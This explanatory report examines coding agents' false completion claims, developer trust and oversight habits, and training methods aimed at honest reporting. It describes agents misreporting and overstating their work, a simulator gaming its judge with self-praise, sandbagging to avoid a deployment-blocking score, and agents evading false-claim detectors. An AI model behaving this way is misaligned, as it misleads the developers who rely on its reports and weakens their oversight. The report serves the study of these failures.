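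That fits poorly with the view. Nearly 80% of respondents used Claude Code, so many of them were judging similar agents. If experience had taught them what such agents do well, we might expect them to agree more. Differences between their projects could explain some of the disagreement, since a category like "testing" covers both prototypes and payment systems. But for six of the seven types of action in the survey, respondents who worked on safety-critical systems approved without close review more often than other developers did.

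About 41% of the survey's respondents also said they often encountered agents that claimed completion while parts were missing or broken. This measures how many developers regularly notice the problem, so it doesn't give the share of reports that are false, and it can't include false claims that nobody noticed.

More than half of respondents (57%) said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked for (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. They seem to worry most about the agent doing the wrong job, which is hard to notice from a permission prompt for a single command.

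Developers who carefully reviewed agents' code were not clearly more careful about agents' actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, such as reading sensitive files or connecting to outside services. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues note that quick approval can be sensible for a familiar command, so these approvals are not all mistakes. But only 20% of respondents logged or audited what agents did, so most had little to compare with an agent's claims about its own actions.

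Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who grant agents more autonomy compensate with other precautions. They compared autonomy in each activity with approval habits for each type of action, and in 48 of the 77 pairs, developers who gave more autonomy also approved more often without close review. Greater autonomy was not associated with greater use of any safeguard. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more.

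Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers grant more autonomy, and sorted 175 answers into four categories. Some answers fit more than one category.

| What developers wanted | Share of answers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable work | 66% | The agent gets the task right, checks its own work and understands the project |
| Observable work | 35% | The agent shows what it does and why, and asks instead of guessing |
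| Bounded work | 34% | The developer decides what the agent can access, change or deploy |
| Reversible work | 19% | The developer can undo changes and limit the damage from mistakes |

Reliability is the only one of the four wishes that a track record can demonstrate. A team can provide much of the rest on the first day, with an action log, restricted permissions and a way to restore earlier versions. At least one of the other three wishes appeared in 59% of the answers, so many developers would apparently grant more autonomy without waiting for a longer record if they could see and undo what the agent did.

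The survey relies on developers' descriptions of their own habits, and each developer answered it only once. It can't show whether a person's autonomy ratings rise with experience, or establish cause and effect. The researchers also discarded more than half of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished suspiciously fast.

### What larger surveys add

Industry surveys show that delegation is growing quickly. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents used agents at work daily in 2025 and 37% did in April 2026. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, found that the share of developers willing to leave writing application code to AI rose from 18% to 50% in a year, as reported in ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026). For code review, the share rose only from 33% to 43%. Agents also improved over that year, so individual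 developers' growing experience with them cannot explain all of the increase.

A later JetBrains survey of 28,945 developers found that 60% of those with one or two years' experience thought AI's solutions were better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more (IT之家, *全球近 3 万开发者洞察*, 2026). Experience with agents may raise trust while experience with software lowers it, or more experienced developers may write better code. In the same survey, 58% said they needed more time to review what AI produced.

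Stack Overflow's main survey for 2026 collected 30,903 valid responses from volunteers, who are not a random sample of developers. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents said they trust AI when they can easily verify its work, and only 6.6% would trust it with important decisions. Stack Overflow (2025) found that 46% did not trust the accuracy of AI output, but that survey asked a different question, so comparing the figures doesn't show a trend. Prashanth Chandrasekar, Stack Overflow's chief executive, says in TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* that developers' scepticism now "acts as a critical safeguard".

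Developers' scepticism protects a project only if they act on it. In a January 2026 survey by Sonar, a vendor of code-review tools, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they reviewed it before committing it. The exact figure is unclear, because ITPro's report on the survey, *So much for ‘trust but verify’*, says in its headline that nearly half don't check. Sonar also benefits if companies worry about unreviewed code. Still, given Lee and See's account, we would expect a gap between trust and reliance in busy people. In the same survey, 38% said that reviewing AI-generated code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's.

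Another vendor, Temporal (2026), which sells software for running agents, surveyed more than 550 engineers and engineering leaders. Although 41.1% ran into agent-related issues at least daily, 85.5% trusted agents' output at least somewhat. "Somewhat" is a broad category, and a developer who trusts an agent somewhat and checks its work may be well calibrated.

### Whether growing autonomy is learning or habit

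This leaves open whether people delegate more because they have learned when they can or because they have got used to it. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may matter more in practice than the stakes of each task, and that the software may encourage this, since many agents set permissions for a whole session or project. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A click on that button, perhaps made in a hurry, still applies to later commands however well or badly the agent performs.

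Defenders can reply that people acting from habit would not interrupt more as they gain experience. This reply has some force, but less than it seems to, because people who stop approving each step can refuse an action only by interrupting.

Supporters of this view have a better reply, which is that manual approval is a habit too. The testers who refused 5% of dangerous commands after 50 prompts were not exercising much judgement, so requiring their approval for every action would have looked like oversight but provided little of it. This is a good argument against constant prompts, but it doesn't show that people watch the agent attentively once they turn the prompts off, which the experiment did not test. Their attention might also fade after many successful sessions, if it fades after many harmless prompts.

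Wu and colleagues propose that teams decide how much autonomy agents get, instead of leaving it to individual habit. A team would agree on which actions may proceed freely, which need approval and who checks their effects, with stricter rules for riskier actions. Autonomy could still grow, but only if someone decided to extend it.

A team can also give an agent more freedom to act without putting more trust in its reports. Nuro, which Anthropic cites as a user of auto mode, runs research agents overnight and has people review the finished pull requests in the morning. A team could do that and still apply every step of the acceptance procedure, so the first two views differ mainly on whether a good record should eventually exempt an agent from the final check.

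Experience with an agent justifies giving it more autonomy only if someone has checked the agent's claims. A developer who has accepted 200 reports and verified ten has evidence about ten, even if the other 190 have made them more comfortable. Any false claims among the unverified reports would count in the agent's favour, and the developer would check even less. The problem would be much smaller if agents reliably reported their own failures.

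## The view that agents should be trained to report honestly

The third view is that model developers should fix false reports in training, because agents probably learn to make them there. An acceptance check protects one team on one occasion, and other teams have to run their own. A model that reliably writes "I pushed the merge but haven't looked at the pull request" helps all its users, including those who would never have checked. It also helps any agent that later relies on the report.

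An honest agent would also save reviewers work by listing the checks it skipped. Without that list, a reviewer may have to read dozens of tool calls that the agent already has in its context.

Supporters can also argue that the problem won't go away as models improve. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that oversell their work and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on larger and harder tasks. That is his own experience, but Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review sets of files, then compared each agent's final report with the files its tool calls showed it had opened. More capable models in the Claude and GPT families were no less likely to mislead the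 user after an incomplete review.

### How training could produce false reports

Reinforcement learning is now a standard way to train coding agents, according to *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). The model attempts a programming task, hidden tests run on the code it delivers, and the results determine its reward. Training then makes higher-reward attempts more likely.

Smyth and colleagues explain that many training set-ups give one score at the end of an attempt, which reinforces the edits, the commands and the closing message together. If the code passes the tests, training also reinforces whatever the agent wrote about it. This doesn't by itself favour false reports, since accurate reports of good work are reinforced too. But a wrong fix can pass the tests, and then the agent is rewarded for saying the work is done.

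Training may not reward an honest report of failure. GRPO, a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task, and the model learns from them only if their rewards differ. Suppose an agent tries a hard task eight times and fails the tests every time, but claims success in seven of its reports and admits failure in one. The tests give all eight attempts a reward of zero, so training does not favor the honest report.

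The incentive to misreport is more direct when the grader reads the report. Many tasks have no adequate tests, so a person or another model judges the result. A grader who relies on the agent's summary may prefer a confident account of half-finished work to a frank one, and training then rewards the false statement itself. This incentive should be strongest on long tasks, where doing the work takes far more steps than claiming to have done it.

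### The simulator that praised its own output

Yang and colleagues illustrate the last step with the Qwen Team's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a model that simulates the software an agent works with. The simulator predicts what a terminal, website or phone app would return, given the agent's command and the history so far. Developers can train agents on the simulation as well as on real systems.

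During training, a judge model rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The simulator learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. This raised its scores but did not make its predictions more accurate.

The Qwen Team made three changes. It based a tenth of the combined reward on programs that check correctness. It required the judge to compare predictable content exactly with the real output, so self-praise there earned nothing. Finally, it showed the judge only the simulator's prediction and not its reasoning, where the simulator might also have praised itself.

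This shows that a model can learn to win over a judge by claiming success. However, the simulator was predicting other software's output, not describing its own work. The Qwen Team also doesn't report how often it did this.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) has an example closer to a work report. A model learned to answer questions, and another model, the judge, graded its answers against a rubric, or list of criteria. During training, the first model increasingly claimed that its answers satisfied the rubric, even when the derivation or explanation was missing, and the judge could give those answers high scores. The researchers regraded the answers with a stricter judge, which had to quote the text that met each criterion. An answer lost credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading.

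Empty assurances don't always fool a judge. Yang and colleagues cite tests in which a fixed persuasive answer that said nothing about the task won less than 1% of comparisons before a GPT-4 judge. More structured attacks won far more often. So an assurance probably has to exploit the judge's particular weaknesses to work, and an agent can learn such assurances in training.

### What remains conjecture

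It is fairly well established that graders sometimes give credit for claims of success and that models learn to exploit this. It is less certain that this explains why commercial coding agents make false reports, because outsiders can't see how companies train them.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, found that inaccurate self-reporting makes up a growing share of agent failures. They suggest that rewards may favour correct code and completion-oriented answers, while honest reporting is harder to measure. But they studied conversations between developers and agents, which can't show what happened in training. Smyth and colleagues also leave their explanation untested, though they cite one piece of evidence from a model developer. OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

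An experiment on models from the o3 line gives this view some support. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) instilled opposite beliefs in versions of a model. One version believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and the other believed the reverse. These beliefs had little effect on how readily a model from early in reinforcement learning would lie, but much more effect on a later one, which broke its promises in only 9% of cases when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A second task, which tempted the model to falsify figures in a log, gave a similar result. Reinforcement learning seems to have made the model's honesty depend more on what it believed the grader would reward.

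False reports could also arise when the graders did nothing wrong. If an agent finishes nearly all its training tasks, finishing the work and saying that it is finished almost always earn the same reward. The agent could learn either habit, and nobody would notice which until it met a task it couldn't easily complete. Better graders would not fix this, because the agent would need practice on tasks where the honest report is "I didn't finish".

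### Training a model to confess

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to reward honesty separately. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

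A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets a further reward for admitting it. If an admission reduced the reward for the answer, training would discourage the model from admitting that it cheated.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences but did not get the lengths right. The labels could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model admitted that it had not met the requirement.

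OpenAI used this kind of task to test whether confessions would still be honest when the judge was weak. The same judge rewarded both the answers and the confessions. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting bad answers because the model had learned to trick it. But the confessions became more accurate, and eventually the model admitted nearly every failure.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why the two might move in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. Cheating pays better. In the confession, the choice is between denying the cheating and admitting it, and honesty pays when

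chance that the judge confirms a true admission > chance that the judge believes a false denial

Even if the judge believes half of all denials, the model does better by confessing as long as the judge confirms more than half of its admissions. Confirming them should be easy when the model can point to the trick it used. Checking one admitted fault is also simpler than searching a whole answer for unknown ones.

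### What the confession results leave open

Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, OpenAI reports an average false-negative rate of 4.4%, which it defines as the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess. The rate is therefore a share of all answers, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess in 22% of those cases. The average is encouraging, but a team would also need to know how often the model misbehaved to work out how often it confessed when it did.

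Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer training run. When the model had done nothing wrong, training changed little because the confessions were already mostly right. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to name an instruction it had broken, instead of just expressing uncertainty about whether it had misbehaved. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which concerned sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In most of the missed cases, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to avoid a score that would stop its deployment.

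For work reports, the most serious limit is that almost all the missed confessions came from genuine confusion. The model had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction or hadn't noticed its mistake. Many unfaithful claims by coding agents may have the same cause. The agent that left the database tables missing seems not to have noticed its mistake, so it probably would have confessed to nothing. At best, it might have listed among its uncertainties that it had never restarted the server.

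A confession also does not change the original report, so someone has to request the confession and show it to the person deciding whether to accept the work. Because its format is fixed, Barak and colleagues warn that a model might honestly answer the questions people ask without revealing problems they hadn't thought to ask about. OpenAI calls the research a proof of concept and says it used relatively little computing power and data.

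Two later methods also train models to disclose misconduct. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (2026), Lee, Chen and Korbak trained agents to call a reporting tool when they covertly misbehaved, which cut undetected successful attacks by GPT-4.1 from 56% to 6%. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes training an honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the main model works. Training the reporter therefore can't damage the main model's other abilities or make that model's own reports more honest.

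### Rewarding accurate work reports

Yang and colleagues recommend a more direct remedy, which is to score an agent's work reports separately from its work. To test such a score, they would keep the work the same and vary the report. In one session, an agent reported that it had added a tooltip in seven places on a web page, but in one of them it had added only the supporting code. An overstated report would count all seven tooltips, a faithful one would count the six that were added and note the missing one, and an over-hedged one would withdraw the whole claim. All three should get the same score for the task, and the faithful one should get the best score for reporting.

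The over-hedged version matters because an agent can avoid false claims by saying very little. A developer who gets "some changes may be incomplete" after every task doesn't learn which changes to check.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how a similar problem can arise in training. Two models judged whether programs were correct, and the researchers varied the reward for an honest verdict of "buggy" relative to the reward for a bluff. Raising this ratio made honesty more attractive on buggy programs, but it also pushed the models towards calling correct programs buggy. The paper estimates that this second effect begins when the expected reward for the honest verdict is a little over twice the reward for bluffing. There was almost no ratio at which honesty rose from the start without false alarms rising too. Even at a ratio of 2, one model's rate of recognising correct programs fell to 65%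 early in training before recovering. Verdicts on short programs are much simpler than work reports, but developers would have to watch for the same trade-off.

Scoring reports also requires someone to know the truth. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that training based only on behaviour cannot directly reward a model for saying what it believes, because developers usually can't see its beliefs. But they can reward true statements, and a model then does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be true. The paper compares this to a football referee whose calls are checked after the match by an infallible video reviewer. He does best by saying what he thinks happened, even though he will sometimes be wrong.

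For coding agents, the action log can replace the video reviewer for checking many claims about what the agent did, but not most claims about the results. Rewarding honest reports therefore depends on the same kind of evidence that the first view requires. The developer gathers this evidence during training, hoping that users will need to gather less of it later.

### What developers and outsiders measure

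AI companies publish system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks, and some of these now cover whether the model reports its work honestly. Smyth and colleagues report that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from its subagents without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours the company found in coding traffic. The companies audit their own models, so a developer choosing between two agents also needs results from someone who has given both the same test.

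Smyth and colleagues' file reviews provide such a comparison, and the results are not reassuring. After problems with o3, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. Three GPT-5.6 models that OpenAI released later left 219 reviews incomplete and disclosed the gap in only 14. In 48.4% of the incomplete reviews, they explicitly claimed to have covered everything, and in most of the rest they didn't mention what they had skipped.

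The result suggests that honesty learned on impossible tasks may not carry over well to tasks the model could have finished, such as a review where it read half the files when all of them were available. It doesn't prove that OpenAI's training failed, because the two kinds of task are different and there are no results for o3 on the same reviews, so GPT-5.6 could be better than its predecessor. Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough while the rest of training still rewards the appearance of completion.

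Claude Opus 5 did better, disclosing the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews (41%), though it still misled its users in the other 36. The researchers designed the reviews mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the test against Anthropic's models. Each company's models ran in that company's own software, so training might not explain the whole difference. Still, the difference between 41% and 6% is large, and it suggests that frequent misreporting is avoidable.

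### When better reports lead to less checking

Critics of this view can grant that training helps and still object that users can't tell whether it worked, because an honest "Done" looks the same as a false one. Training mostly concerns what Lee and See call purpose, which users know little about.

Training agents to report more honestly could do harm if it leads people to check less. Suppose a team receives 100 completion claims, 30 of them false. It checks 80% of claims at random and catches every false one it checks, so it accepts six false claims on average. After better training, only ten of 100 claims are false, but the team now checks 20% and accepts eight false claims on average.

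The team caused this by checking less. If it had kept checking 80% of claims, it would have accepted only two false ones. The 60 checks it saved may be worth two more mistakes if those mistakes do little harm, but people don't always decide so deliberately how carefully to check. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers refused fewer dangerous commands after a long run of harmless ones, and a long run of true reports could have a similar effect.

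Supporters have a stronger reply if training makes reports more informative as well as lowering the error rate. An agent that writes "the tests pass, but I haven't tried this in the real application" tells the reviewer what to check first. The team can then make 20 checks where the agent admits doubt, plus a few elsewhere to find out whether its confident claims are accurate. If they are, the team has a good reason to check less.

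Independent tests could show users whether training worked, but a model might behave differently in a test than in real use. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* warns that a model that strongly seeks reward might keep its promises only because it infers that someone is grading its honesty. Results also depend on the type of test. Smyth and colleagues cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which standard safety training removed misaligned behaviour from chat-like tests but not from tests of agents at work.

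Yang and colleagues warn that an agent trained with an imperfect detector of false claims might learn to evade the detector instead of reporting more accurately. The detector's score would improve without any benefit to users. A developer could guard against this by keeping a second detector out of training and using it only for measurement, ideally on reports from ordinary work. The agent has less reason to expect a grader there, and users need to know how often those reports are false to decide how much to check.

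## How often work reports are false and what they leave out

Estimates of how often agents report falsely range from about 2% to 76%, mostly because the researchers counted different things. The same agent can have different rates per report, per complaint and per failed task, so each figure is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

### Where the sessions come from

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection of agent sessions behind much of this evidence. Developers install a tool from Entire.io that saves the transcript of each session and links it to the code they commit. If they publish those logs in a public repository, the researchers' software collects them. The current version holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, and about 69% of the sessions are from Claude Code. Two of the main studies of work reports used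 an earlier release with about 5,800 sessions.

The developers in SWE-chat are volunteers, early adopters who work on public code. Some sessions may also be missing, because a developer who gives up and commits nothing may leave no log. Baumann and colleagues calculated the possible effect on their success ratings, which a language model assigned to each session and which averaged 73.2 out of 100. If 20% of all sessions were abandoned and missing from the data, and each scored zero, the average would be 58.6. Nobody knows the real share, or whether abandoned sessions contain more false reports than logged ones.

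### How many reports contain an unfaithful claim

To find out how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each session that had one. They excluded reports that fell outside the study or were impossible to classify, which left 435. One researcher checked the claims in each report against the conversation and tool records before it, and a second verified the labels.

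They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%). Of those 162, 62 had one such claim, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The labelling rule was fairly lenient towards the agents. Annotators labelled a claim unfaithful only if there was evidence against it or it clearly went beyond what the records established, so a lack of testing was not enough by itself. When they couldn't settle a claim, they left it unlabelled but still counted the report among the 435, which lowers the rate. But the rule also counted small errors that few people would delay a release to fix, such as a report that described a list as having "infinite scroll" when the user had to press a "Load more" button.

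With a sample of this size, chance alone could put the figure anywhere from 33% to 42%. Yang and colleagues also don't call it a rate for the whole collection. They took one report per session, so each report from a long session was less likely to be selected than the only report from a short one.

They don't give a rate per claim, but one can be estimated from their test of a detector on 2,356 claims from 409 of the reports. The detector's published precision and recall imply that about 480 of those claims, or roughly a fifth, were unfaithful. The reports averaged nearly six claims each, so if unfaithful claims were scattered at random, about 70% of reports would contain at least one. Only 37% did, so unfaithful claims tend to occur together, and a reviewer who finds one has good reason to read the rest of that report more carefully.

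### What the false claims are about

Yang and colleagues used a different set of claims to identify the kinds of mistakes agents make. They started with 1,221 cases of inaccurate self-reporting from an earlier study and kept those where a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They excluded 56 claims that they could not judge from the records, which left 339 claims.

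| Category | Claims | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Part of the required work was missing (110), the promised behaviour failed under some condition (71), or a partial check stood in for proof (56) |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The report gave the wrong result for a check (21), the wrong history of an action (13) or a wrong number (11) |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent presented a guess as the established cause (25) or stated an incorrect rule about how something works (17) |
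| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent credited real work or information to the wrong object (13), the wrong version (12) or the wrong source (3) |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims belong in two categories.

Overstated success can be hard to spot even in the diff. In one session, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page and search again to see all the serious security findings. The edit was correct, but the web page sent its own limit of 100 with every search, so the new default never applied. In another session, an agent was asked to give every version of a database table the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But for some tables the code returned before creating the indexes, and the tests had not covered those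 tables.

Misreported observations are usually easier to catch. The agent that counted 14 pending tasks instead of ten had the correct directory listing in its log, so a reader could have opened that entry and counted the tasks.

A faulty explanation may misdirect the next repair. One user asked an agent why a line was missing from the output of a tool called Fractor. The agent said Fractor doesn't print that line in a dry run, a trial that changes nothing. The user then produced a dry run that included the line, which disproved the explanation but left the actual cause unknown.

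Misattributed evidence can look very convincing because it comes from real work. One agent reported production "deployed and healthy" based on a real health check, but the check was of an older build. In another case, a user wanted a card on a web page to show the reason for an error. The agent edited a similar list on the settings page instead, then reported that the reason would show in the card.

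All these percentages describe unfaithful claims that a user noticed and an agent admitted. People are more likely to notice that an application still doesn't work than that the explanation for a successful repair is wrong. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3% of unfaithful claims in general, and applying that figure to the 162 reports in the random sample would be a mistake.

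### Misreports that developers objected to

The 1,221 cases came from Tang and colleagues, who used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for what they call misalignment, breakdowns in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A second pass discarded nearly half of the candidates because the conversation did not support them, leaving 16,118. Two experts read 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

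Misreporting appeared in 22.58% of the breakdowns. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. In over a quarter of the misreports, the agent had also broken an instruction, and it often said it had met the developer's condition when it had not.

This is a share of complaints, so a developer can't use it to work out how many reports are false. It amounts to about 3,640 misreports, so developers complained about a misreport in at most 18% of the sessions. Yang and colleagues looked at just one report per session and found unfaithful claims in 37% of them. The two sets of sessions only partly overlap, but the gap suggests that many false claims draw no objection, either because nobody notices them or because they seem too minor to mention.

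Tang and colleagues also found that between February 2025 and April 2026, breakdowns became less frequent per user message, while misreporting made up a growing share of them. Misreports could still have become less frequent. For example, if breakdowns fell from 10 to 6 per 100 messages while misreporting's share rose from 20% to 25%, misreports would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 100 messages.

The growth in misreporting's share of breakdowns may also reflect a change in which agents people use. The rise is not statistically significant within either code-editor sessions or command-line sessions alone. Command-line sessions had fewer breakdowns per message than editor sessions (0.051 against 0.132), but misreporting made up a larger share of those breakdowns (26.66% against 20.36%). Command-line sessions also became more common over the period, which would lower the overall rate of breakdowns and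 raise misreporting's share even if no agent had changed. It is safer to conclude that misreporting has declined less than coding errors have, and may not have declined.

Agents seldom fix problems unprompted. Of the 1,504 breakdowns visibly resolved in the conversation, the agent resolved 91.49% after an objection, the developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99% (about 45 cases). These figures cover every kind of breakdown, not just false reports. The self-correction figure is probably too low, because a breakdown only entered the data if a developer objected or made a correction. An agent that withdrew a false claim before anyone complained would usually not be counted.

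How often agents correct themselves also depends on the kind of error. They corrected malformed commands themselves in about a fifth of the cases where the resolution was visible, since the computer returns an error message immediately. A false sentence in a report produces no error message, so the agent may have no reason to look at it again.

Breakdowns also cluster by project. After a session with a breakdown of any kind, the next session in the same repository had one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. Each type of breakdown, including misreporting, also tended to recur from one affected session to the next. A team's rate could therefore be well above or below any published average.

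### What reports leave out

A report can be true in every sentence and still omit the step that a reviewer most needs to know about. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this by matching each claim in a report to an action in the log. They define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions that a claim refers to ÷ all logged actions)

Across 5,115 SWE-chat sessions, omission averaged 90.6%. Reports referred to 9.4% of what the agents had done, or about one action in eleven.

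The high omission rate is mostly due to the reports being short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so "I updated the seven test files" would count as a single action. Four claims can therefore cover at most four of the 59 actions, which leaves an omission rate of at least 1 − 4/59, or 93%. A report with no omissions would need a claim for every action, including every file the agent opened, and few developers want that much detail.

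A second measure has a similar limitation. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. They compared the list with the log and scored it from 0 to 1, with lower scores for missing or invented actions. The average was 0.20. But a list of four correct actions would score only about 0.13 against a log of 59 actions, so a low score mostly means that the report was brief.

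A thin report doesn't seem to be a sign of trouble, so a reviewer can't pick out the bad sessions by looking for short reports. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

The omission measure also gives every action the same weight. Leaving out a file search is harmless, but leaving out a failed test run or a deleted directory may not be. Of the nearly 356,000 actions logged in this study, 1,148 were commands that can be hard to undo, such as forced pushes and recursive deletes. Reviewers would learn more from the share of those commands that reports mention than from an average over all actions.

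Reports also sometimes include a result that nothing in the log could have produced. In the clearest case, an agent wrote "All tests pass." without starting a test runner, the program that carries out the tests. In another session, an agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the remote repository. The log contained three edits and two commands that inspect the local code, but no push.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a model judge whether the log supported each claim, and it found no support for 35.3% of them. They draw no conclusion from this figure because the model's judgements agreed poorly with a human reader's. The figure also doesn't confirm the 37.24% from Yang and colleagues, which is a share of reports, not claims, and uses a different standard. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich count a claim the agent never checked as unsupported, but Yang and colleagues don't automatically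 count it as unfaithful.

### When the report follows the plan instead of the work

An agent that states a plan and then does something else has two sequences of steps it could describe. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested which one its report resembles. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of the report's sequence appears, in the same order, in each of the others. The difference gives an index, which they call repair:

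repair = share of the report's sequence found in the plan − share found in the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits files but never runs the tests, then reports doing all three steps. All three reported steps appear in the plan and two appear in the log, so repair is 1 − 2/3, or one third. A positive value means the report is closer to the plan than to the work.

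In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, only 38.7% of reports were closer to the plan than to the log. The index measuring how much closer they were to the plan had a median of zero. Agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of their planned steps, and the index rose as the work moved further from the plan (the correlation was 0.55). Reports tended to match the log more closely when the agent had followed its plan, but the typical report resembled the plan more in the sessions that departed furthest from it.

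Part of this pattern follows from how the index is calculated. The index can be positive only if the agent departed from its plan, because when the log contains every planned step in the planned order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. Still, an accurate report of improvised work should match the log better than it matches the abandoned plan, and in the sessions that diverged most from the plan, the typical report did not.

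The index compares types of action, not their content, so a high value doesn't prove that any sentence in the report is false. A high value is still a warning for developers who approve a plan and later read only the report. The report may seem reassuringly familiar even when the agent did something else, and they would need to compare the plan with the log to discover the difference.

### False success on benchmarks

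Transcripts of real sessions often don't show whether the software worked in the end. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, avoid this problem because a program can inspect the final state. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) used two benchmarks to count false successes, failed tasks that the agent reports as done.

The first, tau2-bench, simulates customer service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund, and checks the final state. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight families of models and sorted the 1,730 failures by the wording of the agent's last message. False successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 48% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom. Across models, the rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

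The simulated customer could check the result independently in the telecom tasks, but not in the other two domains. Advani suggests that this check may discourage false claims. The evidence comes from only one domain with 15 false successes, and telecom tasks may differ in other ways.

The second benchmark, AppWorld, is closer to software work. Agents operate simulated apps for tasks such as email, shopping and payments, and record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish. Advani excluded two agent designs that never recorded "fail", and all runs that ended without a status. That left 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of them (75.8%) the agent had recorded "success". The runs used old models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the figure is weak evidence about the models developers use now.

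These are rates among failures. A developer who has just received a success claim wants to know something else, which is how often such claims are false:

share of success claims that are false = false successes ÷ (false successes + true successes)

Agents on tau2-bench had 616 false successes and 8,146 successful runs. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. On AppWorld, the agents recorded 2,014 successes, so 71% were false. These percentages differ far more than the shares of failed runs reported as successes, because the AppWorld agents failed much more often.

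If a coding agent reports success on half of the tasks it fails, the reliability of its success claims depends on how often it fails. When it fails 40% of its tasks, a quarter of those claims are false, compared with about 5% when it fails 10%. As agents become more capable, their success claims can therefore become more reliable even if they report failure no more honestly. Giving them harder tasks could reverse that gain.

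### Why the rates differ

Another group of researchers examined 8,600 sessions, many from SWE-chat, and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2%. This figure seems to contradict the others.

| Source | What the researchers counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | Breakdowns that involved misreporting | 16,118 breakdowns that developers objected to | 22.58% |
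| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Actions that the report refers to | All logged actions, averaged over 5,115 sessions | 9.4% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | False successes | Failed runs | 45% to 48% in airline and retail, 3% in telecom |
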